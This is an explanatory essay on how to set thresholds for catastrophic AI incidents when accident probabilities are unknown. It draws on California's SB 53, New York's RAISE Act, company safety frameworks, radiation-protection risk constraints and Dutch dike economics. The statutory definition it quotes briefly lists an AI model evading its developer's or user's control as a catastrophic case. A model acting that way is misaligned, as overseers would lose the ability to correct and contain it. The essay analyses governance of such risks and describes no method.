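# Setting thresholds for catastrophic AI incidents when accident probabilities are unknown

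## What thresholds for catastrophic AI incidents measure

Thresholds for catastrophic AI incidents are limits that governments and AI developers set in advance to mark where an AI system becomes too dangerous, or dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. A catastrophic AI incident is a single event in which an AI system causes or materially contributes to mass casualties or very large economic damage. Examples would be an epidemic that a novice started with a chatbot's help, or a cyberattack, run by an AI model, that cut off a country's hospitals and power stations. Neither has happened, so those who set the thresholds have no record of past cases from which to estimate how often such events occur, and the main laws and company policies do not give a probability for them. Regulators of radiation, nuclear plants and aircraft faced a similar difficulty decades earlier, and they did not all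 resolve it in the same way.

### Five kinds of threshold

A "threshold" can refer to several different measurements, and a number that makes sense for one does not make sense for another. This applies, for example, to thresholds for a model that helps criminals break into company networks.

A severity threshold is the amount of harm above which an incident counts as catastrophic. A legislature might decide that a break-in is catastrophic if it destroys more than $1 billion worth of property. Because the threshold describes an event, an official can apply it only to damage that has already occurred or to an imagined scenario.

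A risk threshold is a limit on the combined likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example that fits the hacking model. The likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a stated amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. The threshold limits the increase because criminals also break into networks without AI. To apply it, someone has to estimate how likely the damage is with and without the model.

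Capability thresholds set a level of model ability that triggers safeguards or a halt, without requiring an estimate of how likely or how severe the harm would be. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, a model that can automate entire cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets needs strong safeguards before release. Testers can check for this ability by giving the model a practice network to attack, without knowing how many criminals would use the model or what damage they would do.

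A compute threshold is a cutoff based on the amount of computation used to train a model. California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act has one at 10²⁵. Compute is convenient to use because a developer can calculate it before training starts, but it does not directly show whether the model is good at hacking. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to identify models that need a closer look.

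An exposure threshold limits how much of a hazard reaches people, which for AI means who can use a capability and how freely. The hacking model would do less damage if only a few vetted security firms could use it than if anyone could buy access. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) expresses the effect of access as a multiplier on harm, set at 1 for a model that any customer can reach through a public programming interface. Restricting access lowers the multiplier below 1. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can raise it above 1, because anyone can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. As an invented example, if the hacking model would add two billion dollars of expected damage a year under public access, and the limit were one billion, the developer could release it only under conditions with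 a multiplier of 0.5 or less.

Only the risk threshold includes likelihood. People who set the other kinds of threshold may have had a likelihood in mind, but readers cannot recover it from the threshold itself.

### Where laws and companies put the severity line

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, was the first law in the United States on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in property damage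 or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

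Under this list, expert help to a human counts only if it involves weapons of mass destruction. On a plain reading, the definition would therefore exclude a billion-dollar break-in that a criminal directed step by step with the hacking model as adviser, but would include the same break-in if the model had worked alone.

New York first set a higher casualty threshold than California's, then adopted California's. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "critical harm" as 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least a billion dollars in damages. The governor signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, New York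 State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopts California's definition almost word for word, including the figure of more than 50 people, and adds that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, as does an Illinois law of July 2026 whose definition is "virtually identical", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). As of October 2026, only California's threshold is in force.

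Companies have set their own thresholds much higher. OpenAI counts harm as "severe" only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023 and since rewritten, used similar figures but had a stricter test of causation. The AI model had to cause the devastation directly, and the devastation had to be something that would not have occurred without it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties in California and the EU, covers risks of more than 50 fatalities or a billion dollars in property losses from one incident, but OpenAI's older framework keeps the higher threshold. An attack that killed 500 people and injured few others would therefore be a catastrophe under California law but would not meet OpenAI's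 own definition of severe harm, unless it also did hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) criticizes Anthropic's 2023 thresholds for lacking clear and rigorous justification. The policy did not explain why the threshold should not be 10,000 or 100,000 deaths, or why it should be hundreds of billions of dollars in damage rather than hundreds of millions. Kasirzadeh also warns that a company could argue for a higher death toll to place its system in a lower risk class and escape stricter rules. OpenAI justifies a high threshold on the grounds that the worst risks should get attention in proportion to their size, but this does not establish whether the threshold should be hundreds or thousands of deaths.

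Kasirzadeh was criticizing a company policy, but the criticism also applies to the statutes. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, and the findings that open the enacted law do not explain why it was lowered to 50. The law also requires a yearly review of several definitions, including "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", but not "catastrophic risk". How much this matters depends on what the threshold is used for. A threshold of 50 instead of 100 adds little burden for a company that must report a danger, but a regulator who wanted to use the threshold to ban models would need to justify the number better.

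A regulator deciding which models to permit needs more than a severity threshold, because such a threshold classifies outcomes rather than systems. Suppose a specialised hacking model has a one-in-ten chance of contributing to a billion-dollar attack within a year, and a customer-service model has a one-in-ten-million chance. The harm is the same size in both cases, so a regulator who considered only severity would have to permit both models or forbid both. California's definition requires a "foreseeable and material" risk, which takes some account of likelihood, but the legislature put no number on either word. The law also doesn't require a developer to withhold a model simply because it poses a catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set their own capability thresholds and reduce the risk, follow that framework, summarise their assessments when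 they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state.

New York's original bill prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Judging whether a risk is unreasonable requires some idea of how probable the harm is. The amendment replaced that article with one that imposes transparency duties and contains no such ban.

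### The promise at Seoul

At the AI summit in South Korea in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Koessler and colleagues report that the text let companies define these thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. The commitments therefore did not require a risk threshold, although one would have been a natural way to keep a promise about intolerable risks.

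Most companies set their thresholds by capability. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published company safety policies, according to Anterola and colleagues. Koessler and colleagues, writing in the year of the summit, found no company that had set a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept, and they doubted that anyone could tell whether capability thresholds kept risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI has since moved some way towards measuring risk, and reports in its 2026 framework that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. But it still sorts models into tiers by capability, and its rule for accepting the remaining risk contains no figure.

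### Probability, frequency and expected harm

A frequency is a count over time or over trials, such as twelve successful attacks a year or three successes in a hundred attempts. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely something is, and people can assign one to an event that has never occurred, using expert judgement or a model of how it might happen. If incidents arrive independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−λ). For rare incidents, this chance nearly equals the rate. A rate of 0.01 a year gives a chance of about 1 per cent, whereas a rate of 3 a year gives 95 per cent.

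Catastrophes can have a probability above zero even if none has been recorded. If they happened once a year on average, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in three years. A short period without a catastrophe can therefore rule out only very high rates, and regulators of dangerous industries care about rates far lower than one a year.

Expected harm combines likelihood with severity: multiply the probability of each event by the harm it would do, and add up the results. Anterola and colleagues write it for each route of attack as

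E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year (a frequency), P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm from a success. The contribution of AI is the difference between this product with the model and without it. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on company networks, that 2 per cent succeed and that each success costs $5 million. Expected harm is $100 million a year. If the hacking model raises the attempts to 3,000 and the success rate to 3 per cent, expected harm becomes $450 million, of which $350 million is due to the model. The rise in the success rate is a measure of uplift, meaning how much an AI system raises a person's chance of success over what they could do without it.

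Each of those attacks causes far less than a billion dollars in harm, but a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a single $350 billion disaster would have the same expected harm. Expected harm is therefore a poor guide to catastrophe as California defines it, which depends on what happens in a single incident. A limit on expected harm could block a model that causes many small thefts while allowing another that carries a small chance of catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues face this mismatch when they compare yearly cybercrime losses with the billion-dollar threshold in SB 53, and they treat the comparison as one of rough magnitude only.

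A single probability can also hide the difference between randomness, which risk analysts call aleatory uncertainty, and ignorance, which they call epistemic uncertainty. If you know a coin is fair, you still can't predict the next toss, and studying the coin further won't help. If you have never seen the coin, you also don't know whether it is fair, but a few hundred tosses would give you a good idea. Similarly, two regulators might each put the yearly chance of an AI-enabled disaster at one in a thousand. One is confident in that rate. The other thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the true rate is one in a hundred and a 90 per cent chance that it is practically nil. Their expected harm is the same, but the second regulator has much more to gain from waiting for better tests, because the tests might show which rate is correct.

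### What "unknown" can mean

People who call the probability of an AI catastrophe unknown may mean that the data are missing. Biological weapons are the clearest case. An analyst can write down a risk model, which is a chain of steps from hazard to harm with a likelihood and a harm value attached, but have no reliable data to put into it. When Anterola and colleagues applied their formula to biology, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any numerical threshold, and they listed which evidence was missing.

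Unknown probabilities may also mean that nobody agrees on the steps that lead to harm. AI systems that automate AI research could worsen several other dangers, from loss of control to the concentration of power, but the harm follows no single path that an analyst could break into stages. For this case, Anterola and colleagues drop expected harm and propose watching for a sharp increase in the rate of AI progress.

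For cybercrime, "unknown" means only that estimates span a wide range. Anterola and colleagues rely on a 2026 estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of the central estimate, so counting only reported cases would greatly understate the cost. The range covers only baseline crime, which occurs without AI assistance. Anterola and colleagues use their own illustrative values for how many extra attacks a model would cause and how far restricted access would reduce them.

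A regulator can act on a wide range of estimates if its limit lies above or below the whole range. If the limit lies inside the range, the decision depends on where the true value lies. Where analysts dispute the steps that lead to harm, they have no agreed range to compare with a limit.

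## The argument that limits on rare accidents need accident probabilities

The argument that an accident limit needs a probability is clearest in radiation protection. People who work with radiation receive small doses in their ordinary work and could receive much larger ones if something went wrong. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice underlies most national radiation law, recommends limits on the ordinary doses and holds that these limits do not apply to accidents.

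### How a routine dose limit works

Radiation specialists measure dose in sieverts (Sv), a unit that adjusts the energy a body absorbs for the biological damage it does. A millisievert (mSv) is a thousandth of a sievert. The low doses of normal work raise the chance of a cancer that may appear decades later, but they cause no immediate injury. ICRP assumes that this chance rises in proportion to the dose. In its 1990 recommendations, Publication 60, the commission put the chance of a fatal cancer at 0.04 per sievert for workers and 0.05 per sievert for the general public.

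These coefficients convert a dose into a risk. The limit is 20 mSv a year for workers, averaged over five years, and 1 mSv a year for members of the public. ICRP kept both figures when it revised its recommendations in 2007. Each year of work at the limit adds a 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008 chance of a fatal cancer, or 8 in 10,000. For a member of the public at the limit, the added chance each year is 0.001 × 0.05, or 5 in 100,000.

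The calculation leaves out the probability that the person receives the dose because it is close to one. ICRP's *Protection from Potential Exposure* (Publication 64, 1993) defines normal exposure as exposure with a probability of one or close to one. A hospital radiographer, for example, will receive some dose this year, and only its size is uncertain. A regulator can therefore limit the risk by capping the dose, and can check compliance by measuring doses.

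Converting dose to risk doesn't require a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, but choosing a limit still does. Billarand, Chambon and colleagues (2022), in *Dose limit values for nuclear installations, radioactive radiation and radiation protection*, describe how ICRP made that judgement. In 1977 it looked at occupations with a reputation for safety, where fewer than 1 worker in 10,000 died on the job each year. Under the cancer estimates of the time, a dose of about 5 mSv a year carried a similar risk. ICRP set the limit at 50 mSv a year because it expected workers under that limit to receive about 5 mSv on average. By 1990 the estimated risk per sievert had risen sharply, and the commission decided that nobody should receive more than 1 Sv over a 50-year working life, which comes to 20 mSv a year. Billarand and colleagues concede that the 1977 argument may seem weak, since it compares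 recorded accident deaths with inferred cancer deaths.

### Why the dose limit fails for accidents

Suppose two workshops each keep a radiation source behind a locked door, and a failure of either lock would give a worker 100 mSv. That dose carries a 0.1 Sv × 0.04 per Sv = 0.004 chance of a fatal cancer. In the first workshop the lock fails about once in ten years, so the worker's yearly risk is 4 in 10,000. In the second it fails about once in 100,000 years, so the yearly risk is 4 in 100 million. The first worker's risk is 10,000 times the second's, although the dose from a failure is the same.

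A regulator cannot use a dose limit to distinguish between the two workshops. If the regulator applies the 20 mSv limit to the dose an accident would cause, both must close. If it applies the limit only to doses workers have already received, both may keep operating until a lock fails. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Meaning and Application of the Concept of Potential Exposure* (1995), written by an expert group on radiation protection, reactor safety and nuclear waste, considered banning every source that might cause such an accident. It called the ban unreasonable because experience had shown that most uses of radiation can lead to someone exceeding the limits.

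The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) calls an exposure that may happen but is not certain to a "potential exposure". Jack Valentin, then the commission's scientific secretary, stated its position in the International Atomic Energy Agency's IAEA Bulletin (1999): "Dose limits do not apply to potential exposures." Regulators must supplement dose limits with risk constraints, which cap the yearly probability that a given source will harm a given person. Valentin was writing about accidents that affect one or a few people, such as someone walking into a room where a powerful source is irradiating goods.

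### The rule for potential exposures

Two things must happen for such an accident to kill someone. The person must receive a dose E, and the dose must prove fatal. Let P be the yearly probability of the exposure and f(E) the probability of death for someone who has received dose E. The probability that both happen is their product, and ICRP requires this to stay at or below a risk constraint R:

P × f(E) ≤ R

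A routine dose limit is the special case in which P equals 1. The rule then becomes f(E) ≤ R, and because f(E) is 0.05 × E for low doses to the public, a cap on the dose is enough. Nobody needs to estimate P for a source whose largest possible dose satisfies f(E) ≤ R, because that source passes however often accidents happen. Whether a stronger source passes depends on P.

ICRP chose R so that accidents would add about as much risk as normal operation does. The IAEA Bulletin gives the derivation from Publication 76, a 1997 report that applied the idea to small-scale accidents. In many well-run workplaces the highest routine doses are around 5 mSv a year, so for workers

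R = 0.005 Sv × 0.04 per Sv = 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000 a year.

Regulators usually hold routine public doses from a single source to about 0.1 mSv a year, so for the public

R = 0.0001 Sv × 0.05 per Sv = 0.000005, or 5 in a million a year.

*Draft Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2006) kept the earlier figure for workers but doubled the one for the public to 1 in 100,000. According to Billarand and colleagues, the final 2007 recommendations used the same figures.

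Dividing R by f(E) gives the highest probability the rule allows for an accident of a given size. The original public constraint of 5 in a million gives the following limits.

| Dose from the accident | Chance that the dose is fatal, f(E) | Highest yearly probability allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mSv | 5 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 10 mSv | 5 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100 mSv | 5 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
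| 1 Sv | about 1 in 10 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Surely fatal | 1 | 1 in 200,000 |

An accident that would give a member of the public 100 mSv may therefore have a yearly probability of up to about 1 in 1,000, whereas the limit for one that would certainly kill them is 5 in a million. Up to 100 mSv, the allowed probability is inversely proportional to the dose. Above that, it falls faster, because high doses are more dangerous per sievert. The IAEA's *Potential Exposure in Nuclear Safety* (1995), a report by the agency's nuclear safety advisers, puts the chance of death at 1 Sv close to 0.1, about twice what the low-dose coefficient would give. At still higher doses, radiation destroys vital tissue and kills within weeks or months.

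Publication 76 suggests counting an injury that maims a worker without killing them, such as losing a finger, as a quarter of a death. A worker's yearly probability of an accident certain to cause such an injury could then be as high as 8 in 10,000, compared with 2 in 10,000 for a fatal accident.

To estimate P, analysts list the ways the accident could happen and break each into steps. The IAEA Bulletin describes a door to an irradiation room that unlocks only if neither of two sensors detects radiation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker tries the door 100 times a year while the source is exposed, and that each sensor misses the radiation once in 1,000 tries. If the sensors fail independently, both miss it once in a million tries, and the worker's yearly chance of getting in is 1 in 10,000. Entry is fatal, so f(E) is 1, and the door meets the constraint of 2 in 10,000. Now suppose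 that one sensor failure in a hundred comes from a power fault that disables both sensors. Double failures become about ten times as common, and the yearly chance of entry rises to about 1 in 1,000, which is five times the constraint. The two estimates differ only in what they assume about how the sensors' failures are related. The IAEA warned that analysts must not take independence for granted, because many very low estimates come from multiplying moderate failure rates in this way.

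### Accident limits that depend on frequency

The rule can also give a dose limit for each accident frequency, since f(E) must not exceed R divided by P. Several nuclear regulators set limits with this general shape for design-basis accidents, which are the accidents that a plant must be built to withstand. Billarand and colleagues report these limits on public doses in Britain and Switzerland:

| Estimated yearly frequency of the accident | Britain | Switzerland |
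|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 mSv | 0.3 mSv |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 mSv | 1 mSv |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10 mSv | 1 mSv |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 100 mSv | 100 mSv |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | none listed | 100 mSv |

The figures are not strictly comparable between countries. Swiss operators must calculate the dose over a full year for a person at the plant's boundary, while Billarand and colleagues note that many countries with lower limits add up the dose over a shorter time. Within each country, though, the pattern matches ICRP's rule. In Britain, once accidents are rarer than 1 in 1,000 a year, each tenfold fall in frequency raises the permitted dose tenfold.

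Both countries are much stricter than the rule requires. A 100 mSv accident with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 gives the most exposed person a yearly risk of about 6 in 10 million, far below the 1 in 100,000 that ICRP now accepts. The IAEA's advisers explained in 1995 why a regulator might want this margin. They also used a ceiling of 1 in 100,000, and calculated that a 100 mSv accident would meet it even with a yearly probability of 2 in 1,000. Over a plant's 40-year life, that would mean almost a one in ten chance of an accident serious enough for the authorities to take countermeasures. The advisers thought this would probably be intolerable and suggested a maximum yearly probability of about 1 in 10,000, the same probability at which the British and Swiss limits reach 100 mSv.

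In Switzerland, the jump from 1 mSv to 100 mSv led to a dispute. The country's radiation ordinance left it unclear which limit applied to an accident with a frequency of exactly 1 in 10,000, which Swiss plants must plan for when they assess earthquakes and floods. The nuclear energy ordinance specifies 100 mSv for natural events of that frequency. A plant whose neighbours would receive 50 mSv in such an earthquake therefore passes, but it would fail under a 1 mSv limit. A plant that exceeds 100 mSv must temporarily shut down and refit at once. Under a parliamentary request, Postulate 18.4107, the Swiss Federal Office of Energy asked three experts how the rules compared with practice abroad. Some of the three had helped to draft the ordinance, so the office also got an outside opinion from Billarand and colleagues at IRSN, the French radiation safety institute.

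They found the Swiss doses in line with those of other countries, although 100 mSv was among the highest, and found no other country that enforced a dose criterion by shutting plants down. On the sudden jump, they replied that comparing doses with a set figure is a check on safety work, not its aim. That is a fair description of how engineers work, but it does not help much at the boundary, where a small revision to an earthquake's estimated frequency changes the permitted dose a hundredfold. ICRP's rule does not settle the matter either, because at a frequency of 1 in 10,000, doses of 1 mSv and 100 mSv both meet its constraint easily. Anyone arguing for the lower limit would have to appeal to something other than the individual's risk of death.

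France takes a different approach to small facilities such as the cyclotrons that produce medical isotopes. Engineers there judge whether a situation that would expose a worker beyond the dose limit is plausible, without calculating its frequency. If it is plausible, the operator must eliminate it. Deciding what is plausible is a rough judgement of probability, so the French approach is consistent with ICRP's argument even though it applies a routine dose limit to accidents.

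### Objections from nuclear specialists

According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, there was "considerable controversy" in the 1990s over whether the International Basic Safety Standards, the main international rules on radiation, should include numerical limits on accident risk. Most member countries thought the methods for estimating accident probabilities were too immature to apply to a broad range of radiation sources, and the standards, published in 1996, left the numbers out. Governments also disagreed about whether one set of values could suit everything from reactors to small sealed sources.

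The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists practical problems with estimating accident probabilities. An analyst may overlook a type of accident, have no data on how long a component lasts, or misjudge how people will behave under stress. Because experts fill these gaps with judgement, they can reach substantially different results from the same data. A regulator with a numerical risk limit would also have to specify what counts as an adequate estimate and defend its assumptions against legal challenge. For most uses of radiation, the expert group preferred to set limits on things that inspectors can test and that reflect the risk, such as equipment reliability, and to use probability estimates as a supplement.

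These are strong reasons against making operators prove a probability, but weaker reasons to think a limit can be justified without one, because someone still has to decide how reliable the equipment must be. The expert group itself pointed out that even the traditional method, in which analysts assume an accident happens and check that the plant can withstand it, involves probability, because analysts leave out accidents they consider too improbable.

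The IAEA's advisers thought it wise not to claim a total accident probability much below 1 in a million a year, because at that level analysts cannot rule out overlooked accidents that are just as likely as the known ones. ICRP's 2006 draft contains a similar warning. The public constraint for an accident that is certain to be fatal is 5 in a million, only slightly above this floor. Expert confidence is also a poor substitute for data. The IAEA report cites psychological research in which people who gave odds of 1,000 to 1 that they were right were wrong more than a tenth of the time. If a catastrophe were so bad that its probability had to be no higher than one in a billion, no analysis could show that a plant complied.

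The IAEA's advisers rejected the idea of forbidding any activity that could cause a sufficiently terrible accident, however unlikely. Aircraft fly over cities with full stadiums, and people live in valleys below large dams, although a single accident in either case could kill thousands. It is also always possible to imagine a worse and less likely accident, and refusing to act could itself lead to some far-fetched disaster. The advisers added that a government that prohibits an activity should do so on grounds consistent with how it treats other dangers. They admitted that the question is harder when the activity's benefits are less obvious or in dispute.

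ICRP itself objected to judging large accidents by their expected harm. The IAEA report gives the example of an accident that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is one a year, but the actual number in any year is either zero or about 1,000. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, Publication 60 advised against relying on expected deaths because they hide this difference. It suggested that decision-makers weigh an accident's attributes separately, although the agency thought broad agreement on the weights would often be hard to reach.

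An average can be useful even if it never occurs. No family has 1.6 children, but the figure helps in planning schools. The IAEA report gives a better reason not to rely on average deaths, which is that society reacts more strongly to several visible deaths in one event than to a larger number spread over many events. A large accident also forces people from their homes and closes farmland, which a death count omits. Similar reasoning limits where the rule P × f(E) ≤ R applies. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency doubted that, for doses above a few millisieverts, people regard a lower chance of receiving the dose as interchangeable with a lower chance of dying from it. For nuclear plants, the IAEA's advisers thought individual risk would be the deciding factor only for accidents with doses below about 10 mSv.

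None of this removes the need for probabilities. As an alternative, the IAEA proposed stating the probability of an accident next to a full description of its consequences, without combining them into one number. Someone who rejects expected deaths as a guide still needs to know whether the accident is likely once in a century or once in a million years.

### Which parts of the argument apply to AI

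Without the radiation terms, the argument runs as follows:

1. A limit on a hazard is justified as a limit on risk only if it keeps the chance of harm at or below a tolerable level.
2. The chance of harm is the chance of the exposure multiplied by the chance that the exposure does harm.
3. Accidents that would cause the same exposure can differ enormously in how likely they are.
4. Therefore, unless a limit is so strict that even a certain exposure would be tolerable, nobody can justify it as a limit on risk without some idea of how likely the exposure is.

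The argument also applies to AI. A capability threshold treats a hacking model the same whether access is public or restricted, although the chance of a catastrophic attack may differ as much as the chance of an accident did between the two workshops. The exception in the conclusion applies too. If a model is too weak to help anyone cause a catastrophe, its developer can release it without estimating how many people will try to cause one. A capability threshold would therefore need no accident probability if it were low enough to allow only such models.

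A defender of AI exposure thresholds could reply that they resemble routine dose limits more than accident limits. People are certain to use a released model, just as radiographers are certain to receive a dose, so limiting access would limit the risk. This works for radiation because ICRP has f(E). Its estimates of cancer risk come largely from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, who received a wide range of doses and whose later illnesses doctors recorded, though the value for very small doses is partly an extrapolation. AI has no comparable population, so no one has measured a curve that converts a level of capability or access into a chance of mass death. There is also little reason to assume the curve is a straight line, since a model that can help with nine of the ten steps in making a weapon may add little danger until it can help with the tenth.

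Deliberate misuse also makes P harder to estimate. Unlike the worker in the two-sensor example, a saboteur would want the lock to fail and would look for the shared power supply to cut it. The low failure rate of each sensor would then offer no protection. The IAEA report notes that past frequencies translate directly into probabilities only if events are independent and their average rate stays constant, but attackers copy one another's methods and adapt to safeguards. The limit itself also changes their behaviour. Unlike workers locked out of an irradiation room, a criminal who loses access to one AI model may switch to a competitor's.

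The ICRP's 2007 recommendations recognise this difficulty in radiation protection. They say that people can often foresee ordinary accidents and estimate their probability, but that malevolent events and the loss of control of radiation sources "are less predictable and call for a specific approach". Even so, the ICRP continued to class the malicious use of radioactive material as a potential exposure. Its 2005 advice on attacks covers how to protect people afterwards and gives no way to estimate how likely an attack is. Radiation protection therefore gives AI regulators a reason to estimate the probability of misuse but no method for doing so.

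ICRP's risk constraint is also unsuitable for catastrophes that could strike people anywhere. It limits the risk to one person from one source, which works for a worker beside an irradiation room or a family living near a reactor. Suppose that AI-enabled attacks killed 1,000 people at random every year in a country of 300 million. Each person's yearly risk would be about 3 in a million, which is below the public constraint of 5 in a million, even though a catastrophe under California's definition would happen every year. An AI limit based on the same idea as ICRP's rule would therefore have to cap the probability of the incident itself, with lower caps for larger death tolls. Plotted against death toll, these caps form a curve, and the IAEA's advisers thought that the choice of such a curve for nuclear plants always seemed arbitrary.

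Any cap would also need a counterpart to R. ICRP based R on the risk from routine doses that it had already judged tolerable, and its reasoning about those doses began with the death rates of ordinary safe jobs. AI developers and regulators have not settled on a tolerable level of everyday AI risk, so they would have to argue for a figure directly.

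## The argument that limits must weigh benefits

Knowing an accident's probability is not enough to decide whether anyone should accept the risk. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues argued in *Acceptable Risk* (1981) that no level of risk is acceptable by itself. People choose between options, and each option combines risks with costs and benefits. Someone who takes a job on an oil rig accepts the danger along with the pay, and might refuse the same danger if a safer job paid as much.

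Suppose a regulator has three options for the hacking model from the first section, with invented numbers:

| Option | Yearly chance of a $100 billion attack | Expected harm a year | Benefit to defenders a year | Net benefit a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $150 million | $50 million |
| Release to vetted security firms | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $120 million | $110 million |
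| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Release to vetted firms is the best choice. If nobody could vet the firms reliably, public release would be the best option left, even though its risk would still be 1 in 1,000. A fixed cap on the probability of an attack cannot give the right answer in both cases.

ICRP requires a weaker form of this comparison before it applies any dose limit. Under its principle of justification, any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation, or only the risk of an accident, must do more good than harm. ICRP tells decision-makers to count the expected radiation harm together with the activity's other risks, costs and benefits. But it requires only a net benefit, because it considers searching for the best alternative to be beyond the responsibility of radiation authorities. Public release of the hacking model would pass ICRP's test but would rank below restricted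 release in the comparison that Fischhoff and his colleagues wanted.

The engineer Chauncey Starr had earlier tried to infer acceptable risks from the risks people already took. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he compared the death rates of activities such as flying and driving with estimates of their value to participants. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones with the same benefit. He also found that the accepted risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

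A regulator could not reliably set a limit by estimating AI's benefits and applying Starr's pattern. The pattern shows only which risks people live with, and they may live with a danger because they do not know about it or cannot avoid it. AI specialists show little enthusiasm for the method. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Basing risk thresholds on the risks people accept in everyday life scored −0.02, while using cost-benefit analysis scored 0.59.

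### Van Dantzig's calculation for the Dutch dikes

On 1 February 1953, a storm flood broke dikes in the Netherlands in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. The government set up a committee to prevent another such disaster, and David van Dantzig, a mathematician in Amsterdam, was one of its advisers. Dutch engineers had once built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record, but an earlier government committee, appointed in 1940, concluded that floods have no practical upper limit, so every dike leaves some chance of a flood. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, van Dantzig (1956) asked how high the dikes should be, given the cost of building them.

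He assumed that the yearly flood probability falls exponentially as the dike gets higher. If it is now p₀, raising the dike by X metres reduces it to p = p₀e^(−αX), where α measures how quickly it falls. Each extra metre costs k, on top of a fixed cost I₀. A flood destroys everything behind the dike, worth V, so the expected loss is pV a year. A fund that earns interest at rate δ needs pV/δ to cover that loss indefinitely. The total cost is

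I₀ + kX + pV/δ.

Raising the dike is worthwhile as long as the next bit of height saves more in the fund than it costs to build. Near any given height, the saving is αpV/δ per metre. The best height is where this equals k, and rearranging gives the optimal flood probability:

p = kδ / (αV)

The optimal probability is lower when the land is more valuable or dikes are cheaper to raise. It is higher when interest rates are high, because a smaller fund can then cover future floods.

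Van Dantzig solved for the height and did not print the probability, but his constants allow a check. For the safest plausible design he used k = 42 million guilders per metre, α = 2.6 per metre and V = 10 billion guilders. He took the interest rate minus the growth of wealth, 2 per cent a year, as the discount rate. These values give

p = (42 million × 0.02) / (2.6 × 10 billion) ≈ 0.00003, or about 1 in 31,000 a year.

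He also doubled V to allow for deaths and the disruption a flood causes, which brings the result to about 1 in 62,000.

Van Dantzig's full model included the slow sinking of the dikes, which he set at a metre a century for this design, with repairs every 75 years. The model gave a dike height of 6.73 metres, compared with the existing 4.25 metres. With his constants, the flood probability would start at about 1 in 170,000 a year and rise to about 1 in 24,000 just before the first repair. He thought that taking the worst plausible value for every constant at once was too pessimistic, and judged that roughly 6 metres would be safe enough.

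The Netherlands later wrote flood probabilities into law. *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* traces these standards to van Dantzig's work and gives 1 in 10,000 a year for the most densely populated areas in the west and 1 in 1,250 along the upper Rhine and Meuse. The stricter standard is still three to six times the flood probability that van Dantzig's formula gives with his cautious constants. Under the formula, that standard would be optimal if the land behind the dikes were worth about 3.2 billion guilders instead of 10 billion. The eightfold difference between regions fits Fischhoff and his colleagues' argument, since the acceptable flood probability depends on what a flood would destroy and how much preventing it would cost.

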